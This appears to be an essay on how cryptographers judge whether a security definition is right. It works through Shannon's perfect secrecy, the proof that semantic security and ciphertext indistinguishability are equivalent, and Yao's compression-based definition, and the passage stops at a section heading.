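# Equivalent definitions as evidence that a security concept is correctly formalized

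## What it means for a security definition to be correct

In cryptography, a security definition is a mathematical condition that an encryption method, or some other system, must meet before its designers may call it secure. Cryptographers need such conditions because "secure" is an ordinary word, and theorems must be stated in exact terms. A mathematical definition meant to capture an informal notion is called a formalization. Sometimes people who start from different ideas of security arrive at definitions that exactly the same systems satisfy. This happened with encryption in the 1980s, and Silvio Micali, Charles Rackoff and Robert Sloan took the agreement of three definitions as evidence that the field had found the right one. The same kind of argument can be made when someone formalizes another informal word, such as "private" in statistics or "deceptive" in research on AI.

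A proof connects one formal statement to another, so it cannot show that a formal condition matches an informal word such as "secure". A security definition therefore needs informal arguments to support it. Alan Turing faced the same difficulty when he proposed a mathematical definition of what a computer can compute, and he admitted that all arguments for such a definition are "fundamentally, appeals to intuition". The claim that his definition is right, which logicians call the Church–Turing thesis, remains unproved. Katz and Lindell quote Turing's admission in *Introduction to Modern Cryptography* and think cryptographers are in the same position.

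### Three ways to be wrong

Suppose a company deploys a cipher with a proof of security, and an attacker reads the messages anyway. The definition of security may not match what the users wanted, the proof may assume that a mathematical problem is hard when it is easy, or the proof may contain an error.

A security definition can easily miss what people want. Katz and Lindell have often asked students to define secure encryption, and the answers tend to come in the same order. Students first propose that no adversary should be able to find the secret key, but a "cipher" that ignores the key and sends the message unencrypted meets that requirement. Next they propose that no adversary should be able to recover the message. A scheme could satisfy this while revealing 90% of the text, which in an employment contract might include the salary. The students then require that no single character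 should leak, but a scheme could still reveal whether the salary is above $100,000. Katz and Lindell accept the answer that an adversary should be unable to compute any function of the message from its encrypted form, the ciphertext.

Even a respectable definition of security can be too weak in practice. One-way security guarantees that no efficient algorithm can recover a message chosen uniformly at random. Blömer (2006), in *Randomness and Secrecy*, describes a company that sends its staff an encrypted note every morning, with the same wording except for the day's password. The note is far from random, so the guarantee does not cover it, and Blömer points to known attacks on such stereotyped messages under RSA, a widely used cipher.

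Specialists get definitions wrong too. Rogaway (2004), in *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography*, recounts how he and Mihir Bellare defined security for protocols that give two parties a fresh key for one conversation. The adversary had to tell the real key from a random one, and the definition made this test the adversary's last move. Rackoff then showed by example that the definition was too weak for some applications that use the key. Allowing the adversary to continue after the test fixed the definition. Rogaway thinks first attempts at complicated definitions will usually contain poor choices or outright bugs.

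A false assumption does a different kind of damage from a wrong definition. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that every algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard problem about whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula, needs time exponential in the number of variables. OpenAI released a refutation in October 2026. The results derived from the hypothesis may still be true, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow noted in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, but they have lost their support. The definitions of security are unaffected because they do not mention 3-SAT.

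Rogaway worried in 2004 that proofs faced a "crisis of complexity", because for some of the more ambitious tasks he no longer found what his colleagues called a proof convincing. Software that checks every step of a proof now offers a remedy, but a person still has to decide whether the statement being proved is the intended one, which is a smaller version of the problem of deciding whether a definition is correct. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, checked the machine-checked statement of the 3-SAT result and found that it does express the intended theorem, with a somewhat weaker bound.

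### A guessing game

In Katz and Lindell's template for security definitions, a scheme is secure if "no adversary of a specified power can achieve a specified break". An adversary is any algorithm that tries to break the system, within stated limits on its computation and access. The definition's attack model specifies what the adversary may see and do. The template does not restrict the adversary's strategy, since nobody can list in advance the tricks an attacker will think of.

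An attack model can be wrong about what real attackers can do. Katz and Lindell mention encryption schemes with sound proofs that were then used on smart cards, where an attacker could measure the card's power consumption and work out the key from its fluctuations. The definition was adequate for a computer that attackers couldn't physically reach, but it didn't cover attackers who could measure power consumption.

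A small game from Rogaway's paper shows how such definitions attach numbers to an attack. A pseudorandom generator is a procedure that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that should look random. Say that the seed has 100 bits and the output 200. In the "real" game, the adversary presses a button and receives the generator's output on a fresh random seed. In the "random" game, it receives 200 fair coin flips. The adversary may press the button as often as it likes but never sees a seed; that is the attack model. At the end it outputs 1 for "real" or 0 for "random". Its advantage, meaning how much better it does than it could by guessing, is

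Pr[it outputs 1 in the real game] − Pr[it outputs 1 in the random game].

An adversary that ignores the strings and tosses a coin outputs 1 half the time in either game, so its advantage is 0. Against a useless generator that returns 200 zeros whatever the seed, an adversary can output 1 exactly when it sees 200 zeros. It is then always right in the real game and wrong in the random game with probability 2⁻²⁰⁰, so its advantage is 1 − 2⁻²⁰⁰, or almost 1.

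An adversary with unlimited time can defeat even an excellent generator. It can try all 2¹⁰⁰ seeds and output 1 if any of them yields the string it was given, which gives it an advantage of at least 1 − 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Definitions of this type therefore consider only efficient adversaries, whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in a security parameter n (here, the length of the seed). They require every efficient adversary's advantage to be negligible, which means smaller than one divided by any polynomial in n once n is large enough. An advantage of 2⁻ⁿ is negligible, but 1/n¹⁰ is too large, because an adversary with that advantage could repeat its attack roughly n²⁰ times, which is still a polynomial number, and become nearly certain of the answer. Rogaway and Bellare prefer to report the advantage itself for a given amount of computation and let users decide what is small enough.

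The proofs that go with these definitions are mostly reductions. A reduction turns any adversary against one property into an adversary against another. Suppose that someone encrypts a 200-bit message by flipping each bit of it wherever the generator's output has a 1, with the seed as the secret key. Suppose also that an adversary A, shown a ciphertext of one of two messages picked by a coin toss, names the right one with probability 1/2 + δ. Then the following procedure attacks the generator:

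1. Press the button once and receive a string Y.
2. Toss a coin to choose one of the two messages, flip its bits according to Y, and give the result to A.
3. Output 1 if A names the right message, and 0 otherwise.

If Y came from the generator, A receives a real ciphertext and succeeds with probability 1/2 + δ. If Y is a run of coin flips, flipping a message's bits according to Y produces another run of coin flips, whatever the message, so A succeeds exactly half the time. The procedure's advantage against the generator is therefore δ. So if no efficient adversary has more than a negligible advantage against the generator, none has more than a negligible advantage against the cipher. If the generator turns out to be weak, the assumption is false, but the argument and the definition remain valid.

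### Shannon's perfect secrecy

The coin flips in that argument form a cipher, the one-time pad, which satisfies a definition that puts no limit on the adversary's computing power. The mathematician Claude Shannon gave this definition in his 1949 paper *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*. He assumed that the enemy knows everything about the system except the key and, before intercepting anything, assigns a probability to each possible message. A system has perfect secrecy if interception leaves those probabilities unchanged.

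Write M for the message and C for the ciphertext, with the key chosen at random and independently of the message. Shannon's requirement, which may be called the odds condition, is that for every probability distribution over messages, every message m, and every ciphertext c that can occur,

Pr[M = m | C = c] = Pr[M = m].

The smallest example is a one-bit message. Let 1 mean "attack" and 0 mean "wait", and let the key be a fair coin flip, 0 or 1. The ciphertext is 0 if message and key are the same and 1 if they differ. Suppose the enemy thinks an attack is 80% likely and then intercepts a 1. That ciphertext can arise from message 1 with key 0, which has probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, or from message 0 with key 1, which has probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The probability of an attack given the ciphertext is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, the same as before the interception. An intercepted 0 gives the same answer.

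A loaded coin breaks the secrecy. If the key is 0 three times in four, the two ways to get ciphertext 1 have probabilities 0.6 and 0.05, so an enemy who sees a 1 raises the estimated probability of an attack to 0.6/0.65, about 92%.

There is another way to say what the fair coin achieves, without mentioning what anybody believes. Under the ciphertext condition, every message produces the same distribution of ciphertexts: for any two messages m₀ and m₁ and any ciphertext c,

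Pr[C = c | M = m₀] = Pr[C = c | M = m₁],

where the only randomness is in the key and in any coin tosses made during encryption. With the fair coin, both messages produce ciphertext 1 half the time. With the loaded coin, "wait" produces it with probability 1/4 and "attack" with probability 3/4.

The two conditions pick out exactly the same ciphers. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

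Pr[M = m | C = c] = Pr[M = m] × Pr[C = c | M = m] / Pr[C = c].

Assume the ciphertext condition, so that every message produces c with the same probability p. Pr[C = c] is an average of these equal probabilities, so it is also p. The fraction on the right therefore equals 1, and the odds condition follows. For the other direction, assume the odds condition, take any two messages, and consider the distribution that gives each of them probability 1/2. If c can occur, the fraction must equal 1 for both messages, so both produce c with the same probability, Pr[C = c]. If c cannot occur, both produce it with probability 0.

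The proof depends on the phrase "every probability distribution". An enemy who is already certain of the message learns nothing from reading it in plain text. If a definition covered only that enemy, a cipher that leaves the message unchanged would satisfy it, and the definition would not be equivalent to the ciphertext condition.

### What the agreement could be evidence of

In the lecture notes *Information-Theoretic Encryption*, Reyzin writes that when two definitions both seem intuitively right, their equivalence gives "some level of assurance" that the formalizations are correct. In this case, we can say fairly precisely how much assurance it gives.

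The ciphertext condition addresses one of Shannon's own worries. He conceded that the enemy's prior probabilities raise hard questions, because it is unclear how anyone could check them, and they might mean nothing for an intercepted communication between Martian invaders. The ciphertext condition contains no prior probabilities, so someone who distrusts them can use it to judge a cipher and reach the same verdict as someone who relies on them.

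But both conditions cover only one message, encrypted with a key that the sender uses once. If the sender encrypts two one-bit messages with the same one-time pad key, the ciphertexts are equal exactly when the messages are, so an eavesdropper learns whether the second message repeats the first. The one-time pad still satisfies both conditions. Because the conditions share an attack model, their equivalence can't show what that model omits.

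The equivalent definitions of perfect secrecy all require at least as many keys as messages. Any ciphertext that can occur must be a possible encryption of every message, and each key decrypts it to only one. Later definitions of encryption therefore require secrecy only against efficient adversaries.

Two definitions are equivalent when exactly the same systems satisfy both, possibly with a stated change in parameters, such as a slightly larger advantage. Equivalence alone is weak evidence that a definition is correct, because anyone can rewrite a definition, good or bad, in other symbols. The evidence is stronger when the definitions are independently motivated, meaning that each began from its own informal idea of what the system should do and nobody shaped one to fit the other. Shannon's pair meets this standard only in part. "The enemy learns nothing" and "all messages look alike from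 outside" are different ideas, but they are so closely related that a few lines of Bayes' rule prove them equivalent, so their agreement is unsurprising.

Katz and Lindell list three kinds of evidence besides equivalence: whether a definition implies the properties people expect of it, whether it rules out the attacks they know about, and whether it survives years of scrutiny. Rogaway puts most weight on use and thinks definitions are best judged in retrospect. A proof of equivalence has the advantage of being a theorem, and it is available before those years of use. If definitions that began from different ideas of security turn out to be equivalent, and the proof takes real work, does that suggest they are correct?

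## The proof that semantic security and ciphertext indistinguishability coincide

The three definitions that Micali, Rackoff and Sloan proved equivalent concern public-key encryption, in which a receiver publishes an encryption key and keeps the matching decryption key secret. Two, semantic security and ciphertext indistinguishability, come from one paper by Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali. The third, by Andrew Yao, is based on data compression. Goldwasser and Micali had noticed that the public-key systems of their day could not protect some very simple secrets.

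### Why encryption needs coin tosses

An eavesdropper also has the public key, so she can encrypt messages herself and compare the results with what she intercepts. This is easy with RSA, the first concrete public-key system. Its public key is a pair of numbers N and s, and the sender encrypts a message m as the remainder when mˢ is divided by N. Sloan (1986), in *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Public-key Cryptosystems*, imagines that the message is one of the numbers 0 to 10. With a toy key of N = 33 and s = 3, the eavesdropper encrypts all eleven candidates in order and gets 0, 1, 8, 27, 31, 26, 18, 13, 17, 3 and 10. If she intercepts 26, she knows the message was 5. A larger N would not stop her, because she doesn't need to factor N or invert the encryption.

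Goldwasser and Micali (1984), in *Probabilistic Encryption*, also objected that a function can be hard to invert and still reveal part of its input. Deterministic encryption always leaks something about the message, because the message determines whether the ciphertext is even, and anyone can see whether it is. They were thinking of card games played by telephone, which are ruined if the colour of a hidden card leaks. Lipton had found that an existing protocol for such games leaked one bit about the hidden cards.

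Encrypting a long random number x that contains a secret bit does not reliably hide the bit. Take the function that sends x to the remainder of 2ˣ on division by 11. When a very large prime replaces 11, nobody knows an efficient way to recover x on an ordinary computer, but the last bit of x is easy to find. With 11, even values of x give 4, 5, 9, 3 and 1, which are exactly the nonzero squares modulo 11, so checking whether the output is a square reveals the last bit. There are fast tests for squares modulo a prime, even a very large one.

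Squares modulo a product of two secret primes are much harder to recognize, and Goldwasser and Micali built their cipher on this. The receiver publishes the product N and a number y that is not a square modulo either prime. For each bit, the sender picks a random x that has no factor in common with N, then sends x² modulo N for a 0 or yx² modulo N for a 1. With N = 33 and y = 2, a 0 becomes 1, 4, 16, 25 or 31, and a 1 becomes 2, 8, 17, 29 or 32, each with probability 1/5. The receiver knows that 33 = 3 × 11 and divides the number received by 3. A remainder of 1 means the bit was 0, and a remainder of 2 means it was 1.

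If an eavesdropper encrypts a 0 for comparison, she will almost never get the number she intercepted when N is of realistic size. To read the bit, she has to decide whether that number is a square modulo N. Goldwasser and Micali assume that no efficient algorithm can decide this for every number. They prove that an algorithm only slightly better than guessing would be enough to break the assumption. The eavesdropper could multiply the number in question by many random squares, which yields random numbers of the same type, run the algorithm on each, and compare how often it outputs "square" with how often it does so for known squares. The ciphertext is much longer than the message, since every bit becomes a number as long as N.

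### One definition for users and one for proofs

Goldwasser and Micali wanted anything an eavesdropper could compute about the message from the ciphertext to be something she could also compute without it. Suppose the sender draws a message m from a distribution the eavesdropper knows, and let f be any function of the message. For an employment contract, f(m) might be 1 if the salary is above $100,000 and 0 otherwise. Let p be the probability of the most likely value of f(m). An eavesdropper who always guesses that value is right with probability p, and no strategy that ignores the ciphertext does better.

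A scheme has semantic security if, for every distribution, every function f, every efficient adversary A, every c > 0 and all sufficiently large n,

Pr[A(E, E(m)) = f(m)] < p + n⁻ᶜ.

E is the public encryption algorithm, and the probability is taken over the choice of message and keys and the coin tosses made during encryption. All messages have the same length, because a ciphertext cannot in general hide the length of its message. The adversary may even pick f after seeing the public key, in which case p is an average over keys. Goldwasser and Micali describe the definition as Shannon's perfect secrecy for adversaries with limited computing power.

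Ciphertext indistinguishability mentions no functions and no distributions. It requires that for any two messages m₀ and m₁ of equal length, every efficient adversary T, every c > 0 and all sufficiently large n,

Pr[T(E, m₀, m₁, E(mᵢ)) = i] < 1/2 + n⁻ᶜ,

where a fair coin decides whether i is 0 or 1. T knows both messages and only has to say which one the ciphertext contains. The early papers call this property polynomial security or GM-security.

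In both definitions, an "efficient adversary" is a family of circuits, one for each n, whose size is bounded by a polynomial in n. Each circuit can have facts built into it for its value of n, such as a particular pair of messages, and we need not show how to find them. The proofs below use this property.

Both definitions require encryption to be randomized. Goldreich (1993) points out in *A Uniform-Complexity Treatment of Encryption and Zero-Knowledge* that if the message is equally likely to be all 0s or all 1s and encryption involves no coin tosses, the adversary can encrypt both candidates and compare the results with the ciphertext, as in Sloan's attack.

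Semantic security is what a user would ask for, but indistinguishability is easier to prove, as Goldwasser and Micali's own cipher shows. Suppose that T outputs 1 on 30% of the encryptions of 0110 and on 50% of the encryptions of 1100. We can get from the first message to the second by changing one bit at a time, from 0110 to 1110 to 1100. The percentage must change by at least 10 points in one of these two steps. Suppose it is the first, and T outputs 1 on 40% of the encryptions of 1110, which differs from 0110 only in its first bit. To test whether a number z from the hard problem is a square, we use z as the encryption of the first bit, add fresh encryptions of 1, 1 and 0, and run T. If z is a square, T has received an encryption of 0110, and otherwise one of 1110. T's output therefore helps us guess whether z is a square, which contradicts the assumption that squares are hard to recognize.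 A direct proof of semantic security would have had to deal with every function and every distribution.

The same step-by-step argument, applied one message at a time, shows that a public-key scheme that hides one message also hides many encrypted under the same key, because the adversary can produce the other ciphertexts itself. The argument does not apply to the one-time pad, which the previous section showed is insecure when reused, because the eavesdropper cannot encrypt messages under the secret key.

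*Semantic Security and Indistinguishability in the Quantum World* (2015) still describes semantic security as a model of what an encryption scheme should achieve and indistinguishability as a technical notion introduced to simplify proofs. *Computational Security of Quantum Encryption* (2016) proves that the two notions are also equivalent for the encryption of quantum states.

### Semantic security implies indistinguishability

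Suppose that an efficient algorithm T, given a ciphertext of either m₀ or m₁, picked by a coin toss, identifies the right message with probability 1/2 + δ. Semantic security covers every distribution over messages, including the one that gives m₀ and m₁ probability 1/2 each. Let f(m₀) = 0 and f(m₁) = 1. Without the ciphertext, nobody can guess f(m) with probability greater than 1/2, so p = 1/2. An adversary who runs T on the ciphertext guesses f(m) with probability 1/2 + δ. Unless δ is negligible, the scheme is not semantically secure.

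This is the easy direction, although Dodis and Ruhl (1999), a widely used source, describe its proof in the introduction to *GM-Security and Semantic Security Revisited* as "by far the most involved part" of Micali, Rackoff and Sloan's work. Two pages later they call the implication very easy and prove it in a few lines. Sloan, whose thesis contains joint work with Micali, calls it the easiest of the four implications needed to connect the three definitions, and refers readers to Goldwasser and Micali's paper for the converse. Reyzin lists an earlier version of Dodis and Ruhl's note, with a title describing a simple proof that GM-security implies semantic security. The introduction evidently has the two directions swapped.

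### Dodis and Ruhl's distinguisher

For the converse, suppose that semantic security fails. Some efficient adversary A then predicts f(m) from the ciphertext with probability at least p + δ, and the task is to build a T that can tell two messages apart. T knows m₀ and m₁ and has a ciphertext of one of them. Dodis and Ruhl let it do the following:

1. Run A on the ciphertext and call its output β.
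2. If β equals f(m₀) but not f(m₁), output 0.
3. If β equals f(m₁) but not f(m₀), output 1.
4. Otherwise toss a coin.

Suppose that half of all contracts specify a salary above $100,000, so p = 0.5, and that A can correctly determine from a contract's ciphertext, with probability 0.7, whether the contract does. If we draw two contracts independently and encrypt one, A's output is correct for the encrypted contract with probability 0.7. The other contract is independent of the ciphertext, so either output is correct for it with probability 0.5.

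| A's output fits | Probability | T is right |
|---|---|---|
| only the encrypted contract | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 | always |
| only the other contract | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | never |
| both contracts | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 | half the time |
| neither contract | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | half the time |

T is therefore right with probability 0.35 + 0.175 + 0.075 = 0.6.

The general calculation is no harder. Write a for the probability that β fits the encrypted message and b for the probability that it fits the other one. T gains when β fits only the encrypted message and loses when β fits only the other. Cases where β fits both or neither add equally to a and b, so they cancel in the difference, and T's success rate comes to

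1/2 + (a − b)/2.

By assumption, a is at least p + δ. To bound b, fix any output β. The other message is a fresh draw, so the probability that its value of f is β is at most p. Hence b is at most p, and T is right with probability at least 1/2 + δ/2.

That figure is an average over random pairs of messages, so T must do at least that well on some pair. For that pair, T violates indistinguishability. In the contract example, T does better than the average on some pair. For half of all random pairs, the answer to the salary question is the same for both messages, and T only tosses a coin. On the other pairs, T is right with probability 0.7 on average.

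Steps 2 and 3 require T to compare β with f(m₀) and f(m₁), which may be impossible if f is hard to compute. Dodis and Ruhl therefore change the definition. They admit only functions for which an efficient circuit, given a message and a proposed value, can check whether the value is correct. Their justification is that a guess is of little use to an adversary who cannot verify it. I don't—

The restriction matters only when f depends on the public key. If f does not, the designer of T can build the values f(m₀) and f(m₁) into the circuit for the chosen pair, so T never has to compute or check f. Functions that do depend on the key need a different argument. An example is the function that returns either the first or the last bit of the message, depending on some digit of the receiver's secret prime.

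### A simulator that encrypts a dummy message

Textbooks now usually state semantic security in terms of a simulator, an algorithm that never sees the ciphertext and must do almost as well as the adversary who does. In this version the adversary may also have some prior information h(m) about the message, gathered perhaps by watching how the sender and receiver behave. For every efficient adversary A there must be an efficient simulator B such that, for every distribution of messages, all functions f and h, every c > 0 and all sufficiently large n,

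Pr[A(E, E(m), h(m)) = f(m)] < Pr[B(length of m, h(m)) = f(m)] + n⁻ᶜ.

In Reyzin's notes, neither f nor h nor the procedure that generates the messages has to be computable.

The proof that indistinguishability implies this property uses one simulator, B, for all functions and distributions. B generates a key pair, encrypts a dummy message (a string of 1s as long as m), gives A the ciphertext and h(m), and outputs whatever A outputs. B therefore succeeds as often as A does on dummy ciphertexts.

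Suppose A does better than B by δ. Averaged over messages, A outputs f(m) more often on real ciphertexts than on dummy ones by a margin of δ, so the margin is at least δ for some message m. For that message, let v = f(m), and let T be a circuit with m, v and h(m) built in that runs A on a given ciphertext and outputs 1 exactly when A outputs v. T outputs 1 at least δ more often on encryptions of m than on encryptions of the dummy, so it distinguishes them, which contradicts indistinguishability.

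The argument does not require computing f. For example, let f(m) be 1 if m, read as a computer program, eventually stops, and 0 if it runs forever. Turing proved that no algorithm computes this function for all programs. But T uses only one message, and the value of f for that message is a single bit that T already contains.

Goldreich extended the proof to adversaries that are ordinary algorithms with nothing built in, so his distinguisher has to find v. It runs A many times on fresh encryptions of m and of the dummy, counts how often each output occurs, and picks an output whose frequency differs clearly between the two. Such an output exists whenever A gains from the real ciphertext, and the search does not use f. Goldwasser and Micali's original proof also finds v by sampling. Their method works for functions that depend on the public key as well, because anyone can make fresh encryptions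 under a given key.

The definition with restricted functions is therefore as strong as the original. The function used to derive indistinguishability only identifies which of two messages was sent, and it is easy to check. Indistinguishability in turn implies semantic security for all functions.

### What the reductions cost

Reductions often weaken the attack they convert, and a large loss can make a proof useless at practical key sizes. Dodis and Ruhl report that their reduction turns a prediction advantage of n⁻ᶜ into a distinguishing advantage of n⁻ᶜ/2, whereas the original reduction gave only n⁻²ᶜ. With n = 1000 and c = 2, an advantage of one in a million drops to one in two million under their reduction and to one in a trillion under the original. An attacker needs roughly 1/x² trials to notice a bias of size x, which is about 4 × 10¹² trials in the first case and 10²⁴ in the second.

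The halving comes partly from how advantage is measured. A distinguisher that is right with probability 0.6 outputs 1 on, for example, 60% of the encryptions of one message and 40% of the encryptions of the other. The difference is 0.2, the same as the margin by which 0.7 exceeds the baseline of 0.5. Laur, in *A Connection between Indistinguishability and Semantic Security*, measures advantage by this difference and finds no loss for any function f, though the running time doubles. His proof shows that a suitable pair of messages exists without showing how to find it. He warns that this is not enough when the adversary can influence which messages the sender encrypts, as an enemy in wartime can.

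The n⁻²ᶜ comes from how Goldwasser and Micali find a pair of messages. They take an adversary that beats the baseline by ε and fix a randomly chosen reference message. If almost every other message produced nearly the same pattern of outputs as this one, the adversary's output would hardly depend on the message, and the adversary could not beat the baseline. So the messages for which some output's frequency differs by more than ε²/10 from its frequency for the reference message must have a total probability of more than ε/10. The attacker draws messages until it finds one of these. Because it can only estimate the frequencies by sampling, the proof guarantees a smaller gap, ε²/20, for the final pair. With ε = n⁻ᶜ, this gap is n⁻²ᶜ up to a constant factor.

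Goldreich's version for ordinary algorithms also has a quadratic loss, to 1/(32n²ᶜ), but for a different reason. His distinguisher must use whatever messages it gets, and perhaps only one in 2nᶜ shows a usable gap. None of these losses affects the equivalence, because the square of a non-negligible advantage is still non-negligible.

### Slips, and how independent the definitions are

Mistakes can occur even in the easy direction, from semantic security to indistinguishability. *Semantic Security vs Indistinguishability Security* (Beame, 2006), a set of lecture notes, compares how well an adversary predicts f(M) from a ciphertext of M and from a ciphertext of an unrelated message drawn in the same way. The proof sets f equal to 1 for every message, but a constant function is equally predictable from either ciphertext, so the printed argument does not establish indistinguishability. The proof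 works if f instead indicates which of the two messages was drawn, and the final bound is then twice the assumed advantage rather than half, as in the notes.

A proof assistant would catch an error of this type. Lupo (2021) built a library for cryptographic proofs in Lean and used it to verify that ElGamal, a standard public-key scheme, meets the library's definition of semantic security. That theorem covers only one scheme. Nobody seems to have published a machine-checked proof of the equivalence itself, probably because the argument is short and cryptographers do not doubt it.

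How much the agreement counts as evidence depends on how different the two definitions were to begin with. Reyzin writes that the equivalence surprises many people, and being unable to tell two messages apart looks much weaker than being unable to learn anything about any message, including the values of functions that no computer can calculate. Dodis and Ruhl, however, concluded from their short proof that the two notions are much more similar than people had believed. History partly supports them, since the same two people proposed both definitions in a single paper, which also proved that indistinguishability implies semantic security. Both definitions also assume an eavesdropper who only listens, so their agreement is not evidence of security against an attacker who can get chosen ciphertexts decrypted. It does give designers a good reason to trust indistinguishability, which on its face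 looks too weak to guarantee what users want. The case for semantic security itself rests mainly on its intuitive appeal, and an equivalent definition from someone with a different starting point would support it more than this one does.

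## Yao's third definition and the changes that made all three agree

Yao (1982) approached encryption through information theory, which studies how many bits it takes to convey a message. Shannon's version assumes that the sender and receiver have unlimited computing power. This makes it poorly suited to public-key encryption, because the ciphertext and public key together determine the message, so a receiver with unlimited computing power who has both needs no more bits. Yao wanted a theory that counts only the information that a feasible computation can extract. Under such a theory, if nobody can feasibly learn anything about a message from its ciphertext, having the ciphertext should not reduce the number of bits needed to convey the message.

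### Counting the bits Alice must send

Suppose Alice has a message for Bob every day, "attack" with probability 10% and "wait" with probability 90%. If she sends each message separately, she needs one bit a day. If she collects many days' messages and compresses them, she needs only about 0.47 bits per message, and Shannon proved that nobody can do better on average. Now suppose Alice and Bob both have the same list of ciphertexts, one for each message, and the public key but not the decryption key. If the ciphertexts reveal the messages, Alice has nothing left to send, and if they reveal a little, she should be able to use fewer than 0.47 bits per message. Under Yao's definition, the system is secure if she still needs about 0.47 bits per message.

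In Sloan's version, Alice and Bob are families of polynomial-size circuits, and they handle nᵏ messages at a time for some constant k. Bob must recover the whole batch, except with negligible probability. C(M) is the smallest average number of bits per message that Alice needs to send when the messages come from a distribution M, and C(M | E(M)) is the smallest average when she and Bob also hold the ciphertexts and the public key. The system is Y-secure if, for every distribution M, these two averages differ by at most a negligible amount. The definition also requires that an algorithm can split a run of Alice's transmissions into individual transmissions, so she can't hide information in where one stops and the next begins.

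Yao's definition concerns the length of a transmission between two cooperating parties, whereas Goldwasser and Micali had started from what an eavesdropper might learn. Alice knows the messages from the start and wants Bob to learn them. No one tries to break anything, guess the value of a function or pick between two candidates. Secrecy matters only because Alice can leave out whatever Bob could work out from the ciphertexts.

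### How a weak cipher saves a bit

Rackoff proved that Y-security implies ciphertext indistinguishability. Suppose an adversary T can tell the encryptions of two messages, 0 and 1, apart slightly better than by chance. Each message in Alice's batch is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2. Without ciphertexts, she must send one bit per message. With them, she can save one bit on the whole batch by sending only whether each message differs from the next.

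If the batch is 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, she sends 1, 0, 1, 0. Bob then knows that the messages are either 10011 or 01100. He runs T on the five ciphertexts to find out which. If T's guesses are 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, they agree with 10011 in four places and with 01100 in only one, so he picks 10011.

If T is weaker, Bob needs a larger batch. If T is right 51% of the time, Bob can use a million ciphertexts, and the probability that he picks the wrong candidate is at most e⁻²⁰⁰. Alice then saves one bit over the whole batch, which is 1/n³ bits per message when n = 100. This saving is tiny but not negligible in the technical sense, so the system is not Y-secure.

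Sloan's write-up treats T's guesses as independent and equally reliable. But all the ciphertexts in a batch use one public key, and T may do well on some keys and badly on others, in which case Bob would choose wrongly. Alice can easily fix this by running Bob's procedure herself and sending everything in full when it fails. She needs an extra bit to tell Bob which she has done, but one bit can cover many batches, so she still sends fewer bits on average.

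For the converse, suppose a system is not Y-secure, so that for some distribution the ciphertexts help Alice and Bob to compress. We replace the ciphertexts on their list, one at a time, with encryptions of an unrelated message r. Once all are replaced, the list has nothing to do with the messages, so the savings must have disappeared. At least one replacement therefore noticeably changes either the length of Alice's transmission or how often Bob succeeds. An adversary who holds a ciphertext of either r or the original message can put it in that place, run Alice and Bob, and judge from the result which message it contains.

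### The claim of 1986

These two proofs, together with the equivalence of semantic security and indistinguishability, show that all three definitions are equivalent. Micali, Rackoff and Sloan (1987), in *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Cryptosystems*, called the definitions "very different" and wrote that their equivalence "provides evidence that the right formalization" of security had been found. They presented the result at CRYPTO 1986, and the full version, Micali, Rackoff and Sloan (1988), appeared in the SIAM Journal on Computing.

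The question mattered, according to Sloan's thesis, because cryptographers had already proved several protocols correct using indistinguishability and couldn't tell whether those protocols were secure in general or only in that particular sense. Sloan thought the best possible outcome would be for definitions that each aimed to be as general as possible to turn out to be equivalent, because then nobody would have to choose between them.

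Indistinguishability and compressibility can give different answers, at least outside encryption, where cryptographers use both to measure how much randomness a distribution appears to contain. Under the first measure, a distribution has k bits if no efficient test can tell it from a distribution that really has k bits of randomness. Under the second, which is based on Yao's idea, it has k bits if no efficient procedure can compress its outputs below k bits and recover them. A distribution that has k bits under the first measure also has k bits under the second, since otherwise the compression procedure would serve as a test.

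In *Conditional Computational Entropy, or Toward Separating Pseudoentropy from Compressibility*, Hsiao, Lu and Reyzin (2007) showed that the converse fails when everyone shares a random string, assuming that squares modulo a product of two primes are hard to recognize. They took the output of a pseudorandom generator and attached a proof that it came from the generator, without revealing anything about the seed. Anyone can check the proof, so the pair is easy to tell from real randomness, but the proof does not help compress the pair. With a seed of n bits, the first measure gives less than 3n + 1 bits, while the second gives at least the length of the generator's output, which can be far greater.

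Details of the definitions matter too. Barak, Shaltiel and Wigderson (2003), in *Computational Analogues of Entropy*, compared three such measures and found that some agree in some models of computation and differ in others. Even two versions of the compression measure can differ if only one allows the compressor to make mistakes. Karanko, in *Different Flavours of HILL Pseudoentropy and Yao Incompressibility Entropy*, proves that one version implies the other, but with a loss of nearly half the length of the string.

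For encryption, the equivalence depends on being free to choose the message distribution, which these measures don't allow. Y-security covers every distribution, so Rackoff could choose one with only two messages, where even a slight ability to tell them apart saves a bit. The original definitions did not always allow this choice.

### The all-zero message

The published abstract states the equivalence without qualification, but Sloan's thesis, which Micali supervised, qualifies the claim: "As originally proposed, the three definitions are not equivalent."

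Goldwasser and Micali had pictured a public-key system as a server. Each user gives the server a security parameter and a description of the expected messages, including their probabilities, and the server issues an encryption algorithm and a decryption algorithm. Sloan calls such a system aware. An oblivious system receives no description of the messages, so its encryption algorithm has to work for whatever messages people send.

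Take an aware system that satisfies indistinguishability and change it in one respect. If the description gives all 100-bit messages the same probability, the new system issues an encryption algorithm that sends the message of 100 zeros unencrypted and treats every other message as before. For any other description, the system does what it always did. (In Sloan's example the message of 100 ones goes out unencrypted as well.)

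The new system fails indistinguishability because an adversary can pick the all-zero message and any other message, then immediately recognize the all-zero message's encryption. The all-zero message almost never occurs, but the attack still counts because indistinguishability puts no condition on how probable the two messages are.

Semantic security, in contrast, averages over the message distribution. When all messages are equally likely, the all-zero message has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so exposing it improves an eavesdropper's chance of guessing any function of the message by at most that much. An adversary would do better with a distribution that gives the all-zero message probability 1/2, but the system would then receive a different description and issue the sound algorithm. The usual proof that semantic security implies indistinguishability switches to such a distribution, so it fails for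 an aware system.

Yao's definition fails to rule out the flaw for the same reason. Alice can leave out at most about 100 bits, and only on one message in 2¹⁰⁰, so the average number of bits she sends hardly changes. Indistinguishability is therefore strictly stronger than the other two definitions for aware systems.

### The repairs and the reasons for them

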